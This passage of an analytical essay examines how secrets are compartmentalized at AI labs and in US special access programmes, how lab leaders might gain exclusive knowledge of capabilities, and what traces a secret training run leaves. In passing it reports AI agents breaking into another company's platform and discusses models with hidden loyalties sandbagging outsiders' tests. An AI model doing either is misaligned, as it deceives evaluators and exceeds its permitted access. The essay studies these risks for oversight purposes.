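None of this stops someone from remembering a method. *A Risk Management Approach to the “Insider Threat”* treats knowledge as a form of access, because a person who knows something about a system can act on it. Restricting copies therefore helps a lab less when people can remember more of what is valuable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of the value of each compartment lies in files too large to remember and 40% in things an employee could explain to a rival. If the lab told all 2,000 employees about all 20 projects but locked the files, one leaker could expose 40% of the total value. That is much less than 100% but still much more than 10%, and every employee would still know the whole picture.

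A lab could do better by sharing results and keeping the methods behind them in compartments, as in Dr. Chen's case. She receives a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, and a thief who broke into her account would not find the recipe there. But someone inside the other compartment wrote that summary, and she cannot check what it leaves out.

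## Who sees the whole in classified government programmes

The United States government has kept secret work in compartments since at least the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, so it has had far longer than any AI lab to find out who ends up knowing the whole picture. Its strictest compartments today are special access programmes, which protect things like advanced weapons and secret operations with tighter rules than the information's classification level normally requires.

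### Who can create a programme, and who learns of it

Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, only six officials or their principal deputies can create a special access programme, unless the president authorizes someone else. The six are the director of national intelligence and the heads of the departments of State, Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security. If no statute requires the programme, the official must find that the information faces an exceptional threat and that the normal access rules would not protect it. These officials must also keep the number of programmes to "an absolute minimum" and the group with access to each one "reasonably small".

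A programme can be acknowledged, unacknowledged or waived. Officials may admit that an acknowledged programme exists, though not what is in it. The existence of an unacknowledged programme is classified. Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, was once unacknowledged, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A waived programme is an unacknowledged one that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress because such reporting would harm national security. The Department of Defense's instruction to its staff, *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), sets out who in Congress may have access to each type.

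| Type | May officials admit it exists? | Who in Congress may have access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Yes | Members of the defense committees, and of the intelligence committees if it concerns intelligence |
| Unacknowledged | No | The same members |
| Waived | No | The chair, the senior minority member, the staff directors and one security manager of each of those committees |

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lists six committees and subcommittees as defense committees, so at most 12 of the 535 members of Congress have routine access to a waived programme that doesn't concern intelligence. The secretary of defense or the deputy secretary can approve access for others.

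Some Pentagon posts come with access to "the entire suite" of the department's classified programmes. The director of the central office that manages the programmes proposes this access, and the deputy secretary approves it every year.

### The officials with access to everything

In July 2010 the Washington Post published *A hidden world, growing beyond control*, the first article in "Top Secret America", Dana Priest and William Arkin's two-year investigation of the secret agencies and contractors that had multiplied since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The article reported that only a handful of senior Defense Department officials, called Super Users, could even know about all of the department's activities.

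Two of the Super Users told the reporters that they could not keep up. "I'm not going to live long enough to be briefed on everything," one said. The other said that he couldn't take notes at his first briefing, and that programme after programme appeared on a screen until he yelled "Stop!" because he wasn't remembering any of it.

Both sources spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check their stories, but they had little to gain from admitting this. People who gave their names described similar problems. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, said the system had grown so much that understanding all of it was a challenge. John Vines, a retired general who had reviewed how the Pentagon tracked its most sensitive programmes, said he knew of no agency with the authority or a process to coordinate all the work that agencies and companies were doing.

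Other statements were more reassuring. Gates did not think the system had become too big to manage, although he sometimes found precise data hard to get. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence until that May, said he had "visibility on all the important intelligence programs" and was confident that his subordinates told him what he needed to know. Blair may well have been right, but he relied on other people to judge which programmes were important.

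Very few people were thus allowed to see everything, and perhaps nobody understood it all. If a department had 300 programmes (an invented figure), an official would need seven and a half 40-hour weeks to get an hour's briefing on each, and would have to start again as the programmes changed. The official would also have to consider 44,850 pairs to look for dangers that arise only when two programmes combine. A spy who took over the official's access would have an easier job, because he would need to look up only the three or four programmes he wanted.

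### What nobody joined up before September 11

Early in 2000 the CIA learned that one suspected al-Qaeda member had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. Neither name went on a watch list until late August 2001, less than three weeks before both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks, listed this among the government's missed opportunities. *Unity of Effort in Sharing Information*, part of the commission's recommendations, calls "human or systemic resistance to sharing information" the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on every source.

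Formal rules explain only part of that resistance. Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed Justice Department memos from 1995 for the failure to share warnings in the summer of 2001. A staff study for the commission rejected this explanation as too simple, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists after the study was declassified. The commission also blamed habit, and the Center for Public Integrity quotes its complaint about a culture in which agencies felt they owned the information they had gathered.

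These failures happened mostly between agencies rather than inside special access programmes, so they are evidence about divided knowledge in general. They still suggest that access rules can understate the problem, because an access list sets the most that people may share, and people who are wary of one another or unsure of the rules may share much less.

Congress responded in 2004 by creating a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies and a National Counterterrorism Center to combine their work on terrorism. More sharing did not give anyone a clear view of what the agencies collectively knew. By 2010, according to the Post, analysts were publishing 50,000 intelligence reports a year, so many that officials routinely ignored a lot of them. On Christmas Day 2009, an airline passenger foiled a bombing after noticing smoke coming from his neighbour's seat. The Post blamed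 the agencies' failure to stop the plot on a lack of focus rather than resources.

### The checks on special access programmes

Congress's main check on these programmes, Section 119 of Title 10, dates from 1987. It required the secretary of defense to send the defense committees a yearly report with a short description of each programme, its milestones, and its past and expected costs. A second yearly report had to justify each new programme and name any existing ones that resembled it. According to an editorial note in the U.S. Code, both requirements ended on December 31, 2021.

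The same section still bars the Pentagon from starting a programme until 30 days after it has notified the committees. The secretary can waive the requirement to include particular information in reports, but section 119 doesn't let him waive the 30-day wait. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, the head of the nuclear weapons agency can waive the wait for the agency's own programmes.

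It is less clear how often the wait applies in practice. The Pentagon groups its programmes under broad headings called umbrellas. The Department of Defense instruction mentions the 30-day wait only for new umbrellas, which the department expects to be rare. When officials put a new secret under an existing umbrella, the central office must notify the committees, but the instruction sets no waiting period.

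Congress has also had to legislate for compartments with other names, since a reporting rule that covers only one kind gives officials a reason to use another. The Pentagon can restrict a project through "alternative compensatory control measures" without making it a special access programme, and Congress passed a separate law with much the same reporting duties for those. A third law requires notice to congressional leaders and a 30-day wait for programmes in other parts of the government.

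Within the executive branch, Executive Order 13526 requires the head of each agency to review every programme annually and entitles the director of the Information Security Oversight Office to access them. But an agency head can limit that access to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone if the programme is extraordinarily sensitive. If only the director has access, this outside overseer may have to judge a complex weapons project without consulting any colleagues.

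The Pentagon's own oversight committee is larger. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) gives it 20 members, with the deputy secretary as chair. Each year they consider whether programmes still need special protection and whether waived programmes should keep that status. The members include senior leaders of the armed services that run many of the programmes. Four under secretaries and the director of the central office serve as "oversight authorities", who must keep the work within its approved scope. The rules allow one official to both manage a programme and oversee it. Such a committee is well placed to notice duplicated work or secrecy that is no longer needed, but it is less likely to object to something its own members want.

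One provision of the policy is worth copying. To gain access, a person must be able to contribute to a programme's "execution or oversight", so checking the work counts as a reason to know about it. If a lab defined need-to-know only by project work, its safety staff could not cite oversight as a reason for access.

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can audit and investigate classified programmes, but federal law lets the secretary of defense stop an inquiry that touches certain sensitive matters, provided that Congress is told.

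### How well the checks work

There is little public evidence about who sees the whole of a classified programme, because most of the people who could judge aren't allowed to publish what they know. Some evidence comes from programmes that are easier to discuss. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the civilian office overseeing purchases for special operations forces can't always get the information it needs or attend relevant meetings. The Washington Times (2026), citing another GAO report, wrote that the Pentagon's research office estimates it knows about 70% to 80% of what the armed services are developing in fields such as hypersonic weapons and AI. That estimate must be rough, because the office would have to know the total to calculate its share.

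Neither finding is specifically about special access programmes. But the heads of both offices sit on the committee that oversees those programmes, and they are unlikely to find sealed work easier to follow than ordinary work. They may have one advantage, because the central office keeps a single database of who has access to what.

Congress has the same problem as the Super Users. On each defense or intelligence committee, each party may have one professional staff member with access to all the non-waived programmes in the committee's jurisdiction. Members' personal aides get no access, so a senator who wants help with a technical question has very few people to ask.

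Lawmakers also depend on the executive branch for witnesses. Pentagon staff must notify the central office when they brief Congress on a special access programme, and the Department of Defense bars contractors from giving lawmakers any programme material without that office's approval. Since November 2026, contractors must also tell the administration about requests from Congress and withhold whatever it considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts (Wakeman, 2026, *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*).

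Secrecy agreements can deter people from talking even to official investigators. In September 2026 the Pentagon suspended the penalties in such agreements for people who share what they know about UFOs with a presidential project that collects government records on the subject. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon offers new ‘targeted legal relief’ for UAP whistleblowers* that officials acknowledged people with direct knowledge had worried about legal liability and losing their clearances. The waiver covers only conversations with that project's team.

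Insiders who do talk can be mistaken. Several told AARO, the Pentagon office that investigates UFO reports, that KONA BLUE was a secret compartment at the Department of Homeland Security for recovering "non-human biologics". AARO concluded that it was only a proposal for a special access programme, which the department's leaders never approved. The witnesses had mistaken a real proposal for an existing programme, and discovering the error required access to the records.

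### Where the comparison with a company fails

The government's access rules have the force of law. The U.S. Code requires the president to establish procedures for access to classified information, and Executive Order 13526 sets basic conditions that apply in every agency. A lab writes its own rules for its commercial secrets and can change them quickly.

Someone who reveals classified information can go to prison. An AI lab employee who tells a friend that a secret project exists mostly risks being fired or sued, although stealing trade secrets is a crime, and a former Google engineer has been convicted of it. A lab should therefore find it harder than the Pentagon to keep a large project secret, which is bad for its security but helps anyone trying to find out whether it is hiding something.

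The government's overseers are also stronger than a company's, despite their difficulties. Voters elect the members of Congress, who can change the law, summon officials and refuse to fund a programme. Because the programmes use public money, members have a reason to ask questions even about waived ones, for which the Pentagon must present its budget justification to the committees' staff directors. A company can fund a project from its revenue or from money it has already raised, without any elected official's approval.

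Frontier labs are also much smaller than the government's classified work as a whole. The Post estimated that 854,000 people held top-secret clearances in 2010, and counted 1,271 government organizations and 1,931 companies working on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence. A frontier lab has a few thousand employees and far fewer large projects, so its chief executive could plausibly keep track of them all. A lab is therefore more likely than the Pentagon to have a handful of people who understand the whole, rather than nobody.

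## How leaders could come to know capabilities that nobody else knows

A chief executive who keeps track of every project at a lab shares knowledge of each one with the people working on it. A leader could know something that nobody else knows only if those people were no longer involved. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how that could happen. It is mainly about a more extreme danger, that a small group could use AI to seize power over a country, and it assumes AI far more capable than the models of 2025. But the steps by which knowledge could become limited to a few people inside a company are fairly ordinary, and some can be compared with what labs were doing in 2026.

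### How the circle shrinks

When Forethought published its report in April 2025, many people knew what the strongest models could do. Employees could use "helpful-only" versions, which have few safety guardrails, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. An employee can test whether a helpful-only model can plan a cyberattack, while the public version may refuse a customer who asks it to.

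Forethought expects companies to restrict access as models become more dangerous. The public might wait a long time for a model with superhuman hacking skills, and even employees might not get access to all of its abilities. An engineer could then use a filtered version of the model every day without discovering what the unfiltered one can do. Restrictions on employees had not gone far by early 2026, when Anthropic described its most capable model as widely used inside the company.

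Such restrictions may not bind the chief executive. Forethought suggests that chief executives could demand unrestricted access without monitoring, arguing that this would make them more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. (A log of an executive's questions could be used against the company in a lawsuit.) Employees would find it hard to refuse, and senior government officials could make similar demands in the name of national security. Forethought doesn't claim that any chief executive has done this. It bases its argument on the authority that chief executives already have, so a rule that nobody may use the most dangerous models alone would help only if the chief executive couldn't waive it.

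Leaders also influence who gets computing power, and may direct more of it to their own projects. A model can do more when it runs for longer or in more copies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as ordinary users have. That figure is rough, but a similar gap could open between colleagues. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). An executive who reserved 5% of that capacity would have 1,500 agents. An engineer with ten agents would use the same model but wouldn't know what 1,500 could achieve together in a month.

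None of this excludes the researchers who build and test the model, because they need access to powerful models to do their jobs. Forethought argues that if AI systems did the research, a company could replace its human researchers, potentially leaving only senior leaders with access to the strongest models. The argument depends heavily on replacing the researchers, because otherwise a leader would still share the secret with everyone who worked on the model.

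### Understating what a model can do

Forethought adds that leaders might be able to hide how capable their models are. The easiest way is to say nothing, since at the time companies did not have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Once AI research is fully automated, a small group could also develop better models without involving anyone else. And if a model were secretly loyal to the leaders, they could tell it to do badly on outsiders' tests.

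That last possibility is the hardest to carry out. Forethought acknowledges that in 2025 developers could train only basic, easily discovered deception into models, and that giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty would have taken so much technical work that someone would probably have noticed.

In a much milder case, which involved no disloyal models, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version. Its best estimate was slightly under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested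 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

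This isn't an example of leaders keeping a capability to themselves. Anthropic employees knew the figures, and the company gave METR the private report, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted to deceive anyone. But the public got a more confident answer than the company had given in private, even though no statement was false. Readers also could do little to check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

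Unreleased models can considerably change an assessment of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably think that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That conclusion doesn't hold once the internal models are included.

### Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific prediction in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before 2030, and that by default its existence will be a closely guarded secret for some months. Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams in an internal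 silo would know what it could do. A few dozen people would have to work out whether it was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously.

Kokotajlo expects leaders to want this secrecy because they will fear that the public will turn against them, that competitors will race harder to catch up, and that they will be shut down or slowed. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the project from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He also expects a company to need fewer people for AGI than Google needed for Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, or Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, both of which became public.

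In his scenario the White House also knows the secret, because he thinks even ill-intentioned leaders would share it. A president who knew nothing might respond to a whistleblower by shutting the project down, while one who was already involved would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

The Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress, and Kokotajlo notes that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. He expects China to find out about a secret AGI project too. If he is right, compartmentalization could keep such a project secret from the public and its representatives but not from the spies it was meant to stop.

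Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in all of this. For example, he could be wrong about secrecy if training AGI required learning from millions of customer interactions, which a company could hardly do unseen. He would rather have companies promise in advance to publish what their best internal systems can do. No company had announced an AGI by his definition as of early December 2026, so his forecast remains untested. But outsiders would also see no announcement in the first months after a company had secretly built one.

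### Whether AI workers keep secrets better

An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely fast progress in which AI does much of the research that produces better AI. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post, suggests that a very small team of scientists could run one in secret by directing thousands of AI workers. This answers the common objection that a project this large would need hundreds of staff, and that hundreds of people can't keep a secret.

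The number of people who know a secret can greatly affect whether it leaks. Suppose that each of them has a 1% chance of revealing it during the project, regardless of what the others do. The chance that nobody reveals it is then 0.99 to the power of the number of people, which is less than 1% for 500 people and about 82% for 20. If AI workers never leaked anything, replacing 480 of the 500 people with them would reduce the chance of a leak from over 99% to about 18%. The 1% is invented, and in reality one person's leak may encourage or frighten the rest.

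*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also gives reasons to think AI workers would leak less than people. A government that wanted perfect secrecy could confine its researchers, listen to their conversations and interrogate them regularly, but that would be expensive and make them less productive. A company can do the equivalent to AI systems cheaply. They can't go home, the company can record everything they read and write and erase their memories, and they have no legal rights that would prevent any of this. The post concedes that a company could record what goes on inside a model without understanding it.

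The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that AI workers are obedient, and in 2026 some of them weren't. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's platform that summer drew far more attention to OpenAI's internal testing than an employee's gossip would have. Whether an AI keeps an improper secret also depends on how the company trains it. Kokotajlo writes that an AGI project would have to choose whether its AI should alert the public or the government if the people in charge became corrupt. Forethought recommends training research AIs to refuse to help anyone get around security or plant hidden loyalties. A leader with something to hide might trust a few loyal friends more than an AI workforce trained this way.

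The post itself concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

### How far AI had shrunk the teams by 2026

All of this assumes that AI can do most of the research, which was not yet true in 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave public figures on how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Reuters reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

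None of the three measurements shows how many people a project needs. Suppose, generously, that "leading" 26% of the work meant taking it over completely. A team of ten could then do its old work with seven or eight people, or keep all ten and get about 35% more done. A company racing its competitors has good reason to choose the extra output. The evidence on speed is consistent with that choice but doesn't prove it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

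Even a smaller team would include people who knew what the model could do. Because no part of the measured work was fully autonomous, someone had to direct or check all of it, and the company had to brief that person. The 26% figure is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic could have run a major project with only its leaders informed.

The share had been about 1% early in the year, so this could change quickly. In Mowshowitz's article, the researcher Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. He is working from a few months of figures, and the last tasks, which include deciding what to try next, may be the hardest to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at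 difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Faster research also means that the same delay in revealing a model hides more progress. If a lab improves its models twice as fast as it used to, keeping a model secret for six months can hide as much progress as the lab once made in a year.

### Leaders may not know everything either

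Knowledge often doesn't reach a company's leaders, though the argument so far has assumed that it does. In a company that is growing very fast, information travels badly even when nobody is hiding anything. Teams split, people change jobs, and a manager who learned something important last month may not know whom to tell. Anthropic has been growing fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that put the figure at $65 billion by July.

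AI agents add to the problem because they produce far more work than anyone can read. Reuters reports that Anthropic screens every action its agents take, which came to more than a billion decisions in August, and that it blocked about one in 47,000. Someone reviewing one decision per second would need more than 31 years to review that month's decisions. Even the blocked actions numbered more than 20,000. Executives have to rely on summaries, as the Pentagon officials with access to everything did.

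Some of the secret knowledge that outsiders imagine may not exist. METR found that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about what to conclude from it.

This is a serious objection to the idea of an all-knowing chief executive, but a less serious one to Forethought's argument, because a leader could be the only person who knows about one dangerous capability without knowing the whole picture. AI may also help leaders handle the volume of information that overwhelmed the Pentagon's officials. An executive could have a model read every project's files overnight and report on them in the morning, though what she learned would depend on how well the model interpreted the files and what it included in the report.

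### Customers, investors and staff

Labs also have strong reasons to talk about their models, because a reputation for having the best one helps them win customers, raise money and recruit. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that AI companies weren't already building in secret in 2025 partly because of this and partly because their founders liked working in public. Mowshowitz describes people with inside information as "shouting from the rooftops" about how fast AI was advancing, which is the opposite of what the secrecy argument predicts.

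These pressures may weaken. A lab can sell a weaker model and keep its best one. Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived, according to a Financial Times headline that Willison reproduces. Keeping such a model back would cost less revenue than one might expect, at least until a rival released something better. Labs may also depend less on new investors. The forum post gives a guess of $10 billion to $100 billion for the cost of an intelligence explosion, with a much wider range possible. In 2025, spending that much meant raising money on a huge scale. A company with annualized revenue of $65 billion might pay for the lower end itself, although much of that revenue goes on serving customers.

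Employees can also resist. Good AI researchers are scarce, and most could find well-paid work elsewhere, so a chief executive who shut them out of the most interesting work might lose them to a competitor. One reviewer of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubted its scenario because labs respect their employees' preferences and companies change slowly. The post calls these counterarguments reasonable but gives them little weight. They probably deserved more weight in 2026, when labs still needed people for all of their research. But staff have bargaining power because they are hard to replace, and they would lose it as AI took over their work. If they want rules that also bind executives, they are better placed to demand them before that happens.

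### What exclusive knowledge adds to a chief executive's power

A chief executive can already hire and fire people, set budgets and decide when to release a model, but she usually has to involve people who know enough to object. Suppose a model behaves alarmingly in a test and she wants to keep using it for research. She doesn't have to give anyone a reason if only she knows the result, but if 200 employees know it, she has to persuade or overrule them, and any of them might go to the board.

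A leader can also bargain with people who don't know what she knows. A regulator might accept a mild rule because it seems adequate for the models it has heard of, while she knows that a much stronger model is already running. But she can't use the secret for some purposes without revealing it, such as convincing investors that her company is worth twice as much, because she would have to show them the capability.

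Leaders would gain more from using a powerful model that nobody else has than from just knowing about it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave Filan two reasons why AI might help people seize power. People with much better AI than their opponents would have a large strategic advantage in manoeuvring for power. They would also need fewer human helpers, who have ethical standards and expect a plausible justification for what they do. Davidson was talking about heads of state, but both reasons apply to a chief executive in a fight with a board or a government. Secrecy would protect the advantage, because opponents can't demand access to a model they have never heard of.

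Exclusive knowledge also makes mistakes harder to correct. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome of a secret AGI project is that its leaders trust a system they shouldn't, perhaps because they want to believe they haven't taken huge risks. He notes that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and that the scientists did calculations and debated the question before concluding that the test was safe. He expects disputes with similar stakes in an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. If only one leader knew about a warning sign, they could debate it only with the AI.

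## The traces a secret training project leaves inside a company

A leader who wanted to keep a training project secret from almost everyone at her company would still need the company's chips and money, and probably some of its people. Using these leaves traces, meaning records or side effects that people outside the project's compartment can see. Most traces have innocent explanations, and how easy they are to spot depends largely on the project's size relative to the company's other work.

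### A month on 100,000 chips

Consider a training run of 10^26 operations, a size that lawmakers have used as a threshold for regulating AI models. The company gives it 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

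or about 29 days.

These chips are roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, when the H100 calculates with 16-bit numbers. The H100 is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, performing 1,979 trillion operations a second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A company that trained its model with 8-bit numbers might therefore finish in about two weeks.

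How much the run stands out depends on how many chips the company has. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab just under a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. A typical frontier lab was therefore using the equivalent of about a million H100s.

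In a fleet that size, the run uses 10% of capacity for the month but only 0.8% of the year's chip time. The engineers who assign chips that month could hardly overlook it, but someone who saw only the annual total would probably miss it.

By late 2026 a million chips was a low figure for the leading labs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending was growing fourfold a year. At the 2024 rental price of about $2 an hour for an H100, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million of them around the clock for three months. The same run would then take up about 4% of capacity for the month and 0.3% of the year's chip time.

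### Who can see the chips at work

The best single trace of a large training run is probably the log kept by the lab's scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which chips and when. Researchers at a large lab submit their jobs to the scheduler, which normally records who submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built what its stock market prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", which spreads its work over four families of chips and several cloud companies. Engineers who maintain a system like this can see that someone has taken 100,000 chips for a month, though the job's label may show only a codename.

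A large job in the log is still ambiguous, because labs use large numbers of chips for many other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models. Some of these experiments need many chips, but only briefly. For example, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that engineers testing a better way to divide work between chips may not have to train a whole model. A secret run could look like one of these tests on its first day, but that explanation would be hard to believe by the third week. Anyone searching the log should therefore look at how long a job lasts as well as how many chips it uses.

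Experiments can also reveal a secret run before it starts. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said a lab has to test its methods before it commits to a long and expensive run. So a team training a new model from scratch would usually leave weeks of smaller jobs in the log first, unless it used a recipe colleagues had already tested.

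Researchers without access to the log may notice that their jobs are waiting longer to run. A 10% shortage is enough to annoy people, but a product launch could cause the same delay.

### What the landlords know

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so their suppliers know how many are running, where, and for how long. A supplier normally can't tell which model a customer is training. But Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs that helps them compete with it. These suppliers have good commercial reasons to study Anthropic's chip use, but little reason to tell its directors what they find.

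Google DeepMind and Meta's lab get their chips from their parent companies rather than from an outside provider, and the parents' infrastructure staff see the usage. Anthropic has begun moving partly in the same direction with a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which it will lease capacity in new data centers. Partners will still manage those buildings, so outsiders will be able to see some of what happens there, but fewer of those outsiders will be direct competitors.

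A secret training run may not change a company's cloud bill. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents chips mostly on long contracts, under which a company pays for the chips whatever it runs on them. If a leader moved 100,000 of those chips from experiments to a secret run, the bill would stay the same, but the experiments that had been using them would stop.

A company that rented extra chips for the run would get a new bill, but the bill might be hard to pick out from its other computing costs. The run uses about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $139 million at $2 each. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The run would have added less than 3% to that.

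### Looking for a run in the power figures

An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding computer equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 145 megawatts. That is about as much as 115,000 average American homes use, and nearly 8% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The data center's operators and the electricity company can measure this. But chips that answer customers' questions also use power, so switching them to a secret run changes the total by much less than 145 megawatts. The pattern of power use may reveal more, because thousands of chips in a large run compute and pause in step, which can make a building's power use rise and fall in a way that serving customers usually doesn't. Operators who noticed the pattern would know a large run was under way in their building, but not whether the lab's own safety staff knew about it.

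Researchers outside the company have to work with much cruder figures. Epoch AI converts the power use that OpenAI discloses into a number of chips, and its 90% range for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. That range spans more than nine times as many chips as the whole example run uses. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing and got 1.64 million, compared with 1.74 million from power use. The two agree well by the standards of such estimates, but they still differ by 100,000 chips.

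The figures for Anthropic agree less well. It reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but a leaked OpenAI memo to investors put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's chip count had been proportional to its spending, it would have had about 730,000 chips, 460,000 fewer than Epoch AI's estimate. That gap is large enough for four secret runs, but Epoch AI offers several more ordinary explanations, such as cheaper chips, growth late in the year, or a difference in accounting. OpenAI was also estimating a competitor's capacity, so its figure may be wrong.

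Outsiders can use power and spending figures to tell which companies could do a large training run, but the estimates are much too rough to show that one of them is doing a run it hasn't disclosed.

### Budgets

A company's finance staff know which team pays for each block of computing, and they see the figures long before investors do. But a secret run is hard for them to flag because it is a genuine research expense. An auditor checks that the company spent the money and recorded it properly, which doesn't require asking what the resulting model can do.

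The run would also fall under research and development, the largest part of the computing bill. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. A $139 million run would be about 1.6% of that total.

A secret training run becomes more visible if someone sorts the company's computing by purpose. Anthropic did this for one week in July 2026 and estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If two-thirds of a million-chip fleet does research, a secret run on 100,000 chips would take 15% of the research computing. Hiding it in a breakdown like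 Anthropic's would require mislabeling two and a half times the share that went to safety work. But a company that measures only one week can miss a run that starts later. To detect it, the company would need continuous figures and a register of approved projects to compare them with.

### Data, code and stored models

Purchases of data can show what a project is for, unlike purchases of chips and power. A lab may license text or pay experts to write practice problems for a model. Procurement staff and lawyers see the contracts, and the seller knows what it sold. An order for general text reveals little, since every model can use it. A set of exercises in breaking into industrial control systems would raise more questions, although a team testing a model's defenses might want the same exercises. A project may also buy nothing, because large labs already own enormous collections of data.

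In a shared code repository like OpenAI's, ordinary engineers may come across a sealed project's training scripts. Separate repositories prevent this, but the administrators who create them still know that they exist and who has access to them.

Engineers save copies of a model during training so that they can restart after a failure, and these copies take up a lot of storage. If a team saved a two-terabyte model every six hours for 29 days and deleted nothing, the copies would fill about 232 terabytes. Storage administrators could see storage use growing even if they couldn't open the files.

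Labs have so many internal models that an unfamiliar one is not suspicious in itself. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to Delaney and Acharya. A storage administrator at xAI who found one more would have had little reason to think anything was wrong.

### Missing colleagues and requests for tests

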